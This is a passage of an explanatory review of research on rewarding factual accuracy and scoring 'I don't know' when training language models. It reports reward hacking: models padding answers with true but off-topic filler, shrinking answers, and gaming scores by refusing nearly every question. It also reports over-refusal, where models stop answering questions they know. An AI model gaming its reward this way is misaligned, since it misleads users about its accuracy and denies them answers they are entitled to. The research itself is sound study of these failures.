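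Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) used this method in *FActScore*. They paid checkers to compare every claim in biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 58% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies, ranging from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. The checking cost about $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic version, whose estimates were within two percentage points of the human ones.

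Precision alone is easy to satisfy, because an answer with a single true claim has a precision of 1. SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, therefore also measures recall, meaning how much correct information an answer contains. With *S* supported claims out of *T* in total, the formulas are

*P* = *S* ÷ *T*

*R* = *S* ÷ *K*, or 1 if *S* is larger than *K*

F1@*K* = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

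where *K* is the number of supported claims expected from a full answer. If *K* is 10, the library reply has a recall of 0.2 and an F1@*K* of 0.31.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (*VERISCORE*, 2024) found that SAFE extracted too many claims. From a text about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, it produced four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place." Human raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's 93% of the time.

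| Tool | Claims it extracts | Evidence | Irrelevant claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Every fact in a biography | Wikipedia | Human checkers set them aside | Precision |
| SAFE | Every fact, rewritten to stand alone | Google Search | A separate step filters them | F1@*K* |
| VeriScore | Only claims that evidence could settle | Google Search | No filter | F1@*K* |

VeriScore has no relevance filter because SAFE's filter also removed claims worth checking. VeriScore is still in use, for example as the main measure in *Only Say What You Know* (2026).

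A claim that these scores count as "unsupported" may still be true. When people checked 320 claims for Song and colleagues, the search results supported 55% of them, contradicted only nine (2.8%), and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%. VeriScore puts the contradicted and inconclusive claims in one category, so a model trained on it loses as much reward for a true figure that appears on no web page as for a false one. PolitiFact similarly puts the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim.

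### Rewarding supported claims

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, turned VeriScore into a training reward because models trained to reason about mathematics and code had become less reliable about facts. On six tests, 45% of the claims made by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had support, compared with 55% for its non-reasoning counterpart. The original VeriScore took about two minutes to check an answer, which was too slow for training, so the researchers ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds.

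An answer in the wrong format earned −1. Any other answer earned

*S* ÷ (1 + *T*) + λ × log(1 + *S*) + μ × *J*

where *J* is 1 if a language-model judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The second term rewards detail and the third rewards relevance and general quality. In the main version, λ was 0 and μ was 0.1, so the reward was the first term plus a bonus of at most 0.1.

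The 1 in the first term avoids division by zero when an answer contains no claims. It also discourages one-line answers, because a single supported claim scores only 0.5. But it favors longer answers when precision is equal. An answer with 4 of 5 claims supported scores 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67, while one with 40 of 50 supported scores 40 ÷ 51, or 0.78.

More generally, an extra claim with probability *q* of being supported raises the average score when

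(*S* + *q*) ÷ (*T* + 2) > *S* ÷ (*T* + 1)

which simplifies to *q* > *S* ÷ (*T* + 1). In other words, a claim pays if it is more likely to have support than the answer's current score. Obvious truths always pass this test. If the model adds ten well-known facts about public libraries to the five-claim answer, 14 of its 15 claims have support and it scores 14 ÷ 16, or 0.88. The short answer can earn at most 0.77, even with the judge's bonus. Removing the 1 would not solve the problem, because ten easy truths also raise plain precision from 0.80 to 0.93.

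In early experiments, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It said he was an immigration attorney, offered to explain immigration law instead, and then gave a long list of correct facts about it. They compared several versions of the reward on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | How often a judge preferred the answer to the original model's |
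|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| First term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| First term and a little weight on detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| First term and judge's bonus | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The judge ranked the version with the most precise and detailed answers lowest, because the model had filled them with general statements. Adding the bonus corrected this and lowered precision by less than two points compared with using the first term alone. Precision was still 23 points higher than the original model's, which is a large gain. However, the researchers measured precision with VeriScore, which was also the basis of the reward, so a systematic mistake in VeriScore could have raised both the reward and the measured precision.

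### All or nothing

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) collected up to ten web pages in advance for each training question. For each answer, a program picked the eight most relevant passages, and a language model compared the whole answer with them. The reward was 1 if the model found no contradiction and 0 if it found any.

They argue that partial credit lets a model raise its score without becoming more accurate. When they rewarded the share of claims that the documents did not contradict, the model wrote true statements that were less relevant to the question. When the checker rated factuality from 0 to 10, the model exploited the checker's bias toward certain styles. Under the all-or-nothing reward, a response with any detected error loses the whole reward, and adding more true claims does not increase it.

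Researchers trained Qwen3-8B with several rewards and compared the results. In the AlpacaEval test, a language model judges the quality of open-ended answers.

| Reward | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| A judge's rating of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore (graded) | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
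| All or nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

This is close to a direct comparison of plausibility and verification as rewards, since the model and the reinforcement learning method were the same. Rewarding a judge's impression made long answers slightly less accurate, while both evidence-based rewards made them much more accurate.

The trained model improved mainly by leaving out false claims. The number of claims in its biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after). This helps readers, who now find about five false claims in a biography instead of 21. Training added little factual knowledge. When the model had to answer every question on PopQA, a test of short factual questions, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training.

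An all-or-nothing reward also strongly favors short answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with five claims has no errors 77% of the time, and one with 50 claims only 8% of the time. Chen, Asai and colleagues countered this by penalizing the model for departing from its original behavior. When they weakened the penalty, the model gave very short, uninformative answers.

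Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used a reward that required evidence for every claim and slightly penalized answers with too little information. In one version of the training, the biographies written by a 4-billion-parameter model shrank from 16.6 claims to 5.2. The share of correct claims rose from 29% to 52%, but the number of correct claims per biography fell from about 4.8 to 2.7. In another version, the model also summarized its reasoning for the checker, and the number of correct claims rose to about 6.1. The researchers describe the overly brief answers as reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task better. When they rewarded the model for making more claims, the answers got longer but less accurate.

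They also tried a graded reward, which made individual claims slightly more accurate than an all-or-nothing reward did. The advantage that Chen, Asai and colleagues found may therefore depend on other details, such as reading the whole answer at once.

### Repeating the experiments

In October 2026, Amatya, Setty and colleagues published *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, the first independent attempt to reproduce five methods of this kind. The five did not include the all-or-nothing methods. The researchers call the *S* ÷ (1 + *T*) method FactGRPO. They first rebuilt each of the five methods as closely as they could in its original setting.

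| Method | What the training rewards or favors | What the reproduction found |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Answers with higher precision | More factual biographies, but less helpful answers than the original paper reported |
| FactAlign | Answers and sentences that pass a check with SAFE | The published model beat its starting point by 2.7 points, but a retrained one lost 2.6 |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers, refusals and supported reasoning | A higher score, with far more refusals |
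| FactGRPO | Supported claims, by the formula above | Precision up by 1 to 3 points, compared with about 20 in the original paper |
| FAITH | Short answers that fit an estimate of what the model knows | Gains on two of four datasets, much smaller on average |

None of the results reproduced in full. The researchers then trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each method and gave all the versions the same tests. These are the results for 490 biographies.

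| Training | Claims per answer | Supported claims | Precision | Precision after filtering out irrelevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

FAITH had the highest precision because it typically answered a request for a biography in about three words. The only other significant gain over the untrained model was in FactGRPO's F1@*K* after filtering, which rose from 0.325 to 0.342. That gain was not significant with a slightly larger *K*. On TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, FactGRPO reduced the share of correct answers from 42% to 23%, and FAITH reduced it to 17%.

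These results don't refute the published ones. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, on a single model, and adjusted a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters. FactGRPO got 400 training steps, about a tenth of the published number, and its reward barely rose, so we can't tell from this study what the full training would achieve. The original finding also has some independent support. When Chen, Asai and colleagues used VeriScore as a reward for a different model, errors in long answers fell by 21 points, although the answers also became less helpful.

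The choice of evidence affected the scores more than the choice of method. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for every method that wrote long answers. With Wikipedia as the evidence, FactGRPO did beat the untrained model significantly. The scores were also noisy. In two runs on the same answers, VeriScore extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time.

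### True claims about something else

Amatya and colleagues also looked for filler, meaning supported claims that don't address the question. They found it in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. The rate across all the methods that wrote long answers ranged from 36% to 46%, so FactGRPO's figure isn't evidence that its reward caused the filler.

The factual part of the reward can be high even when an answer says little about its subject. Asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, one model wrote that it knew nothing about him, explained what garden designers do, and named some famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1. An answer about a humorist called Shaolin described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84. For Rangi Te Kanawa, the model wrote mostly about the opera singer Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67. The researchers left the judge's bonus out of this training run, but it is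 worth only 0.1, and a second run that included it gave much the same results.

Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on more general requests. The untrained model lost about as much as the trained ones. These figures are upper bounds, because the filter also removed relevant claims. Two of the researchers labeled 300 claims by hand, and where they agreed, the filter was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

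In the same exercise, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A model trained on its judgments would therefore lose reward for many claims that the evidence supports.

### A higher score from fewer correct answers

KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. If a model has probability *p* of being right, answering scores 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, on average. Refusing therefore scores higher when *p* is below two-thirds, as it usually is for small models on SimpleQA.

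Amatya and colleagues tested the published KnowRL model on 500 SimpleQA questions.

| | Original model | KnowRL |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 10.2% | 93.0% |
| Answered | 449 | 35 |
| Correct | 9 | 2 |
| Reported score (correct ÷ answered) | 2.0% | 5.7% |

The score almost tripled while the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. The reward favored refusing, but whether the model learned to refuse depended on the details of training. In the researchers' own training runs, the model ended up refusing 97% to 100% of questions when they used the learning rate in the released code or skipped the first stage of training, but only 0.2% when they included that stage and used the settings in the paper.

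### Does the checker use the evidence?

Even a checker that has the right document may judge a claim by how plausible it looks. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by removing the sentence of evidence most similar to the claim and having the checker score the claim again. If the score barely changes, the checker was probably not relying on that sentence, and its verdict should count for less.

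The checker's score *r* runs from −1 (unsupported) to 1 (supported). If Δ is the change in *r* when the sentence is missing, the verdict gets the weight

*w* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(Δ − 0.16) ÷ 0.2))

Suppose the checker scores a claim 0.8 with all the evidence and −0.4 without the key sentence. The drop, Δ, is 1.2, so the weight is 0.99 and the verdict counts almost in full. If the score only drops from 0.8 to 0.76, the weight is 0.35 and the claim contributes 0.28 to the reward instead of 0.8. The method also applies each verdict only to the words that state the claim, so a false date doesn't count against a correct name in the same sentence.

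In a pilot test, three different checkers were all more accurate on the claims where removing the key sentence changed the score most. The effect on training was modest. On a model with 3 billion parameters, the average score over four tests of factual accuracy was 17.9 before training and 23.2 after ordinary training that rewarded correct final answers and the right format. It was 25.4 with FARCA and 24.4 when the researchers counted every verdict in full. KnowRL scored 22.7, slightly worse than ordinary training. Most of the improvement therefore came from rewarding correct answers. Xie and colleagues checked the model's reasoning against Wikipedia passages that came with each question and did not test whether the claims were relevant.

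### What a checked reward leaves open to gaming

Suppose a model can support four claims about the library, and the evidence doesn't mention e-books. The table shows what some possible answers would earn under the two main kinds of reward. It leaves out the judge's bonus and the penalty for drifting from the original model.

| Answer | *S* ÷ (1 + *T*) | All or nothing (no contradiction) |
|---|---|---|
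| The four claims | 0.80 | 1 |
| The four claims and a wrong opening date that the evidence contradicts | 0.67 | 0 |
| The four claims and "lent 41,000 e-books in 2019" | 0.67 | 1 |
| The four claims and ten facts about libraries in general | 0.93 | 1 |
| One of the four claims | 0.50 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 1 |

The all-or-nothing reward doesn't discourage the invented e-book figure, because no document contradicts it. A model could learn to invent claims only on subjects with little evidence, where readers also have the most trouble checking them. Requiring support fixes this problem, but it also penalizes the true figure of 26,500 if the lending log isn't online. FARCA's weighting would reduce the penalty for both figures, because when there is no relevant sentence to remove, the score can hardly change, and the verdict gets a weight of only about 0.31.

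A model can also earn either reward by stating a false figure that a news site has repeated, or by giving an answer that is true but misleading, such as one that reports a library's record e-book lending but not that its building has closed.

Amatya and colleagues suggest rewarding only claims that are both supported and relevant. That would remove the benefit of filler, but someone has to decide which claims are relevant and what an answer should have included. Developers can't check these judgments against web pages as they would a date, so they leave them to a language-model judge, whose preferences a model can also learn to exploit.

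## What should "I don't know" be worth?

Checking answers against evidence separates right from wrong, but developers still have to decide how to score "I don't know." If it earns no more than a wrong answer, the model does best by always guessing. If it earns too much, the model may stop answering, as the published KnowRL model did on 93% of SimpleQA questions.

### Why guessing wins when errors are free

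Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. If a model has probability *p* of being right, a guess scores *p* on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing scores better on average whenever *p* is above zero. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being someone's birthday. Kalai and colleagues point out that, over thousands of questions, lucky guesses like this put a guessing model ahead of a more careful one.

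Their paper states as a theorem that, whatever a model believes about the answer, abstaining is never its best response to a grader that gives credit only for right answers. This is also true of models that can search, because searches sometimes fail. The scoring also favors false precision, because "September 30" might match the reference answer while "sometime in autumn" cannot. Pretraining explains why models make such errors, and the scoring helps explain why later training doesn't remove them.

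Developers use tests to choose between versions of a model, and many also train models on right-or-wrong rewards. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer factual questions from memory, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The model stopped abstaining. Its share of right answers rose from 40.1% to 42.8%, and its share of wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 57.2%.

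### The penalty that sets a threshold

To make guessing unattractive, a test can subtract points for errors. Kalai and colleagues propose one point for a right answer, zero for "I don't know", and a penalty of *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) for a wrong answer, where *t* is the confidence threshold. An answer then scores, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*) ÷ (1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model should answer when its chance of being right is above the threshold and abstain otherwise.

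| Threshold *t* | Penalty for an error | Average score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The September 2025 paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds, the same as KnowRL's.

India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams deduct points for wrong answers, or have in the past, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want AI tests that use such penalties to state the confidence threshold for answering in their instructions, because whether a model that is 60% sure should answer depends on that threshold. They also want the main AI tests to adopt these penalties, since a few separate hallucination tests will have little influence if every leaderboard still rewards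 guessing.

### Ten benchmarks and one comparison

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine of them, including the science test GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to users' requests from 1 to 10. Even under its rubric, "I don't know" may score lower than a "fair" reply containing falsehoods. Language models do some of the grading in four of the ten benchmarks, so a convincing wrong answer may occasionally count as right.

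OpenAI's results on SimpleQA show how much the scoring matters. The table rescores two of its models on 100 questions and adds an imaginary model that never answers.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Always "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| Abstained | 52 | 1 | 100 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 | 0 |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
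| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 | 0 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | −212 | −651 | 0 |

o4-mini is slightly better by accuracy alone, with two more right answers than the GPT-5 model. But it also gave 49 more wrong answers, so it falls behind if the penalty for an error is more than 2 ÷ 49, or about 4%, of the credit for a right answer. People could reasonably disagree about the proper penalty and still agree on which model is better.

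The negative scores are somewhat unfair to both models, because SimpleQA doesn't mention a penalty and they might have abstained more if it had. A penalized score also needs an accuracy figure beside it, because a model that never answers beats both of them at every penalty, as the last column shows.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, publishes both kinds of figure. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks models factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one:

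guessing rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partial answers + abstentions)

On SimpleQA, this rate would be 26 ÷ 78, or 33%, for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 99% for o4-mini. The current leaders' rates are far apart. The September figures below come from Artificial Analysis (2026), the October ones from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, and the November one from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

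| Model | Effort setting | Guessing rate | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Maximum | 92% | September |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 51% | September |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% | October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | October |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% | November |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% | December |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% | December |

In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so the rise from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 may come from the new question set. The fall from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 came with a modest gain in accuracy, which suggests that a developer can greatly reduce guessing without getting fewer answers right.

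A model's guessing rate doesn't show how much it knows or how often it is wrong overall. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score (right answers minus wrong ones), at 67. It therefore answers about 12% of questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right. Someone who uses Fable 5.2 will see few errors overall, but when it doesn't know an answer, it is more likely to give a false one than to say it doesn't know.

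Accuracy on this test now makes up 10% of Artificial Analysis' overall index, a major leaderboard, and the guessing rate another 5%, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. That is roughly what Kalai and colleagues asked for, but if the index simply adds the two parts, a model can lose points for learning a fact. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and abstains on nine. If it learns one of those nine answers, its higher accuracy adds 0.10 points to the index, but its guessing rate rises from 12 ÷ 21 to 12 ÷ 20, which takes off 0.14.

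### Training with three rewards

A developer can also include the penalty in the training reward. In TruthRL, Wei and colleagues gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. A language model compared each answer to a reference. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents provided.

| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
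|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| +1 if right, −1 otherwise | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| +1 if right, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

Training with the three-way reward lowered accuracy by 3.7 points compared with the two-way reward, but halved the errors. On a set of questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the two-way reward got nearly all of them wrong.

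Developers can move the threshold by changing the reward for abstaining. If that reward is *r*, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when 2*p* − 1 > *r*, so the threshold is (1 + *r*) ÷ 2. A reward of 0 fixes the threshold at 0.5 for every question, as Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also note in *TIAR*. Wei and colleagues tried three values of *r*.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
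|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

They recommend a reward of 0 for abstaining because it gives the best score on their main measure, right answers minus wrong ones. But that measure also counts an abstention as 0. If it counted each abstention as half a point, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score higher, at about 52 to 49.

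*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test with two smaller models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Each question had four options plus "I don't know".

| Reward for abstaining | Granite (2 billion parameters): right / abstained / wrong | Qwen (4 billion): right / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49% / 0% / 51% | 61% / 0% / 39% |
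| −0.25 | 46% / 7% / 46% | 60% / 7% / 33% |
| 0 | 15% / 78% / 6% | 56% / 16% / 27% |
| 0.3 | 0% / 100% / 0% | 48% / 41% / 10% |

When "I don't know" was worth −0.5, abstaining made sense only if a model's chance of being right was below 0.25. Blind guessing among four options is right that often, so there was never a reason to abstain, and neither model did. When "I don't know" was worth 0, the two models behaved very differently. Without that option, Granite had been right 46.8% of the time, so answering everything would have scored slightly below zero and never answering would have scored exactly zero. Granite would have done best by answering only the questions it knew, but training mostly taught it to stop answering. Qwen, which had been right 67.5% of the time without the option, gained by answering. The test used only about 100 questions, so the percentages are rough.

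On open-ended mathematics, by contrast, Granite never learned to abstain. Before training, only 0.03% of its answers were "I don't know", so training had almost no abstentions to reward.

### How a model stops answering altogether

Most of these studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and those with rewards below it less likely. GRPO usually also divides each reward's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

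Suppose a model answers a question eight times, with six wrong answers and two abstentions. The average reward is −6 ÷ 8 = −0.75.

| | Reward | Difference from average | Divided by standard deviation (0.43) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each wrong answer | −1 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Each abstention | 0 | +0.75 | +1.73 |

Training makes abstaining more likely, which is correct for this question. But the group contains no right answer, so the model gets no signal that one would have received a higher reward. If one of the six wrong answers had been right, the average reward would be −0.5, and abstaining would still score higher. Abstaining scores below the average only when right answers outnumber wrong ones.

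Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the effect of the penalty's size. If each error loses 9 points instead of 1, the differences become −2.25 and +6.75 and the standard deviation becomes 3.90, so the last column doesn't change. It also stays the same if errors lose nothing and abstaining earns 0.05. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, tried that reward on a model that searches Wikipedia before answering. In principle, the model should have abstained only when it had less than a 5% chance of being right. It refused 99.9% of questions, although the same training with no reward for abstaining had produced a model that answered 49% correctly. When they first trained the model on examples of searching, it refused only 24% of questions, even with a larger reward of 0.2.

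Once the model abstains on all eight attempts at a question, every reward equals the average and the model stops learning from that question. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the "abstention trap" in *KARL*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with TruthRL's rewards on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions people typed into Google. Early in training, groups of attempts with only wrong answers and abstentions greatly outnumbered the other groups that could affect how often the model abstained. With the smallest of three batch sizes, the model soon abstained on every question.

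The published results with this reward fit together fairly well if we compare how often each model was right and wrong before training.

| Model and questions | Study | Right before | Wrong before | Right after | Abstained after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B, medical exams | Jha and colleagues | 65% | 27% | 56% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG with documents | Wei and colleagues | 49% | 44% | 57% | 24% |
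| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG from memory | Wei and colleagues | 40% | 45% | 39% | 45% |
| Granite-3.3-2B, medical exams | Jha and colleagues | 45% | 49% | 15% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NaturalQuestions | Gao and colleagues | 39% | 55% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG from memory | Wei and colleagues | 31% | 48% | 25% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NaturalQuestions | Gao and colleagues | 23% | 45% | 12% | 83% |

The two models that started with more right answers than wrong ones abstained the least. A model that knows less should abstain more, so part of this pattern is intended. But Granite lost two-thirds of its right answers and the last Qwen model lost half, so both abstained on many questions they could have answered correctly.

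### Why known answers disappear too

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how abstention spreads from hard questions to easy ones. Let *a* be the probability that a model attempts a question, *q* its chance of being right if it does, and λ the penalty. In their model, the push on the decision to answer is

*a* × (1 − *a*) × [*q* − (1 − *q*) × λ]

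The part in square brackets is the average score for answering, so a question the model knows should push it toward answering. But the same internal signals influence the decision on many questions, so if most of the training questions are too hard, they also lower *a* for the easy ones. As *a* approaches zero, so does *a* × (1 − *a*), which falls from 0.25 when *a* is 0.5 to about 0.001 when *a* is 0.001, leaving almost no push to start answering again.

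Developers usually add an anchor, a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Che and colleagues show that the anchor's pull contains the same vanishing factor, so it can't be relied on to bring the model back. Meanwhile the average reward climbs from a negative number toward zero, which looks like steady improvement to a developer who watches only that curve.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 500 questions it could answer well. Within ten training steps, the median probability of attempting one of these questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When they repeated the training without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A larger model stopped answering just as quickly and started again after about 6,000 steps, but they ran that experiment only once.

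Their analysis also shows that dividing by the standard deviation can move the threshold. When attempts are rare, a group usually has one answer and seven abstentions. A right answer then gets +2.65 and a wrong one −2.65, whatever the penalty. A developer might choose a penalty of 4.5, expecting the model to answer only when it is at least 82% sure, and instead train it to answer when it is 51% sure. TruthRL avoided this problem because its penalty of 1 already put the threshold at 50%.

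### Changing the reward for abstaining

Gao and colleagues make the reward for abstaining depend on the model's whole group of attempts at a question. If at least one attempt is right, abstaining earns −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is right, abstaining earns +1. In an opening stage, half of the training questions instead use a plain reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else. For those questions, the group with six wrong answers and two abstentions has no effect, because all eight attempts score 0. A later stage uses the group-based reward for every question.

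These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on NaturalQuestions, with scores for two penalties added.

| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| Right or not | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 12.6 | −74.8 |
| TruthRL's three rewards | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 | −7.4 |

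KARL kept more right answers than TruthRL's rewards did, but it also made more errors, so it is better only if an error counts for less than 1.5 right answers. This follows from KARL's reward. When the model makes eight attempts at a question, one correct answer, even a lucky one, makes every abstention in the group count as a failure. Answering therefore earns more reward on average than abstaining when the chance of being right is above roughly 20%. That threshold may be fine for a trivia game, but it is too low for a question about a drug dose.

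Zhang and colleagues set a separate reward for abstaining on each question. They measure how often an ordinary version of the model gets the question right, *p*, and set the reward for abstaining at 1 − *p*^γ, compared with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The "courage" factor, γ, is between 0 and 1. When *p* is 0.3, the expected reward for answering is 0.3. The reward for abstaining is 0.21 if γ is 0.2, which favors answering, and 0.70 if γ is 1, which favors abstaining. The reward also falls when the model refuses more often than expected. With γ at 0.2, the model they had taught by example refused 19% of questions. Its accuracy over all questions fell from 55.2% to 52.9%, while the share of its attempted answers that were right rose from 56% to 66%.

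### Training a model to state its confidence

Another approach makes the model answer every question in training and say how sure it is. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) reward the model for being right and subtract the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability *c* and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The reward is therefore 1 − (1 − *c*)² for a right answer and −*c*² for a wrong one.

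If the true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward changes with *c* at a rate of 2(*p* − *c*). Raising *c* increases the average reward while *c* is below *p* and lowers it once *c* is above *p*, so the model does best by stating its true chance. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right about the library's e-books. Its average reward is −0.27 if it claims to be 90% sure and +0.09 if it says 30%. A model that states its true chance gets an average reward of *p*², so it also gains by being right more often.

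The logarithmic score also rewards honest probabilities, but it has no lower limit, and Damani and colleagues point out that combining it with the reward for being right doesn't encourage correct answers. A model that is 50% sure and says so earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, but it could earn 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this trick and explains that the Brier score prevents it by staying between 0 and 1.

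To fix the collapse, Che and colleagues recommend almost the same reward. The model has to answer every time during training, so it can't learn to always say "I don't know." The developer applies the threshold afterward, when people use the model. An answer with a stated confidence of 0.8 would appear in a product with a threshold of 0.75 but not in one with a threshold of 0.9, and neither product would require retraining the model.

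They also recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier score. With equal weights, the average reward is *p*², which barely changes when *p* is close to zero, so the model gains little reward by improving on its hardest questions. With double weight on correctness, their small model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it would answer at the chosen threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. The larger model ended at 94% accuracy and would answer 98% of questions.

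These results are promising but narrow. Both models belong to one family, the questions had short answers, and the researchers chose a mixture of questions that would cause a collapse under the older method. They also measured confidence from the models' internal activity rather than from what the models said. They cite evidence that a model's stated confidence tracks how committed it is to an answer more closely than whether the answer is right.

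### What refusals cost

When a model abstains on a question it could have answered, the user loses a useful answer. Wei and colleagues found an extreme case when they trained a model on factual questions with R-Tuning, an older method that uses training examples in which "I don't know" replaces the answer to questions the model got wrong. The trained model abstained on 91% of the problems in a school mathematics test, although the original model had solved 83% of the problems. A model trained with TruthRL solved 85% and abstained on 3%. But TruthRL's rewards can also damage reasoning. In Gao and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 64% to 53%, and it abstained on 28% of them.

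Pan and colleagues check for over-refusal with two measures. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, and precision is the share of its abstentions that were justified. A model that always abstains has perfect recall and poor precision. Reporting only the fall in errors, as a company might in an announcement, hides whether the model abstains too often.

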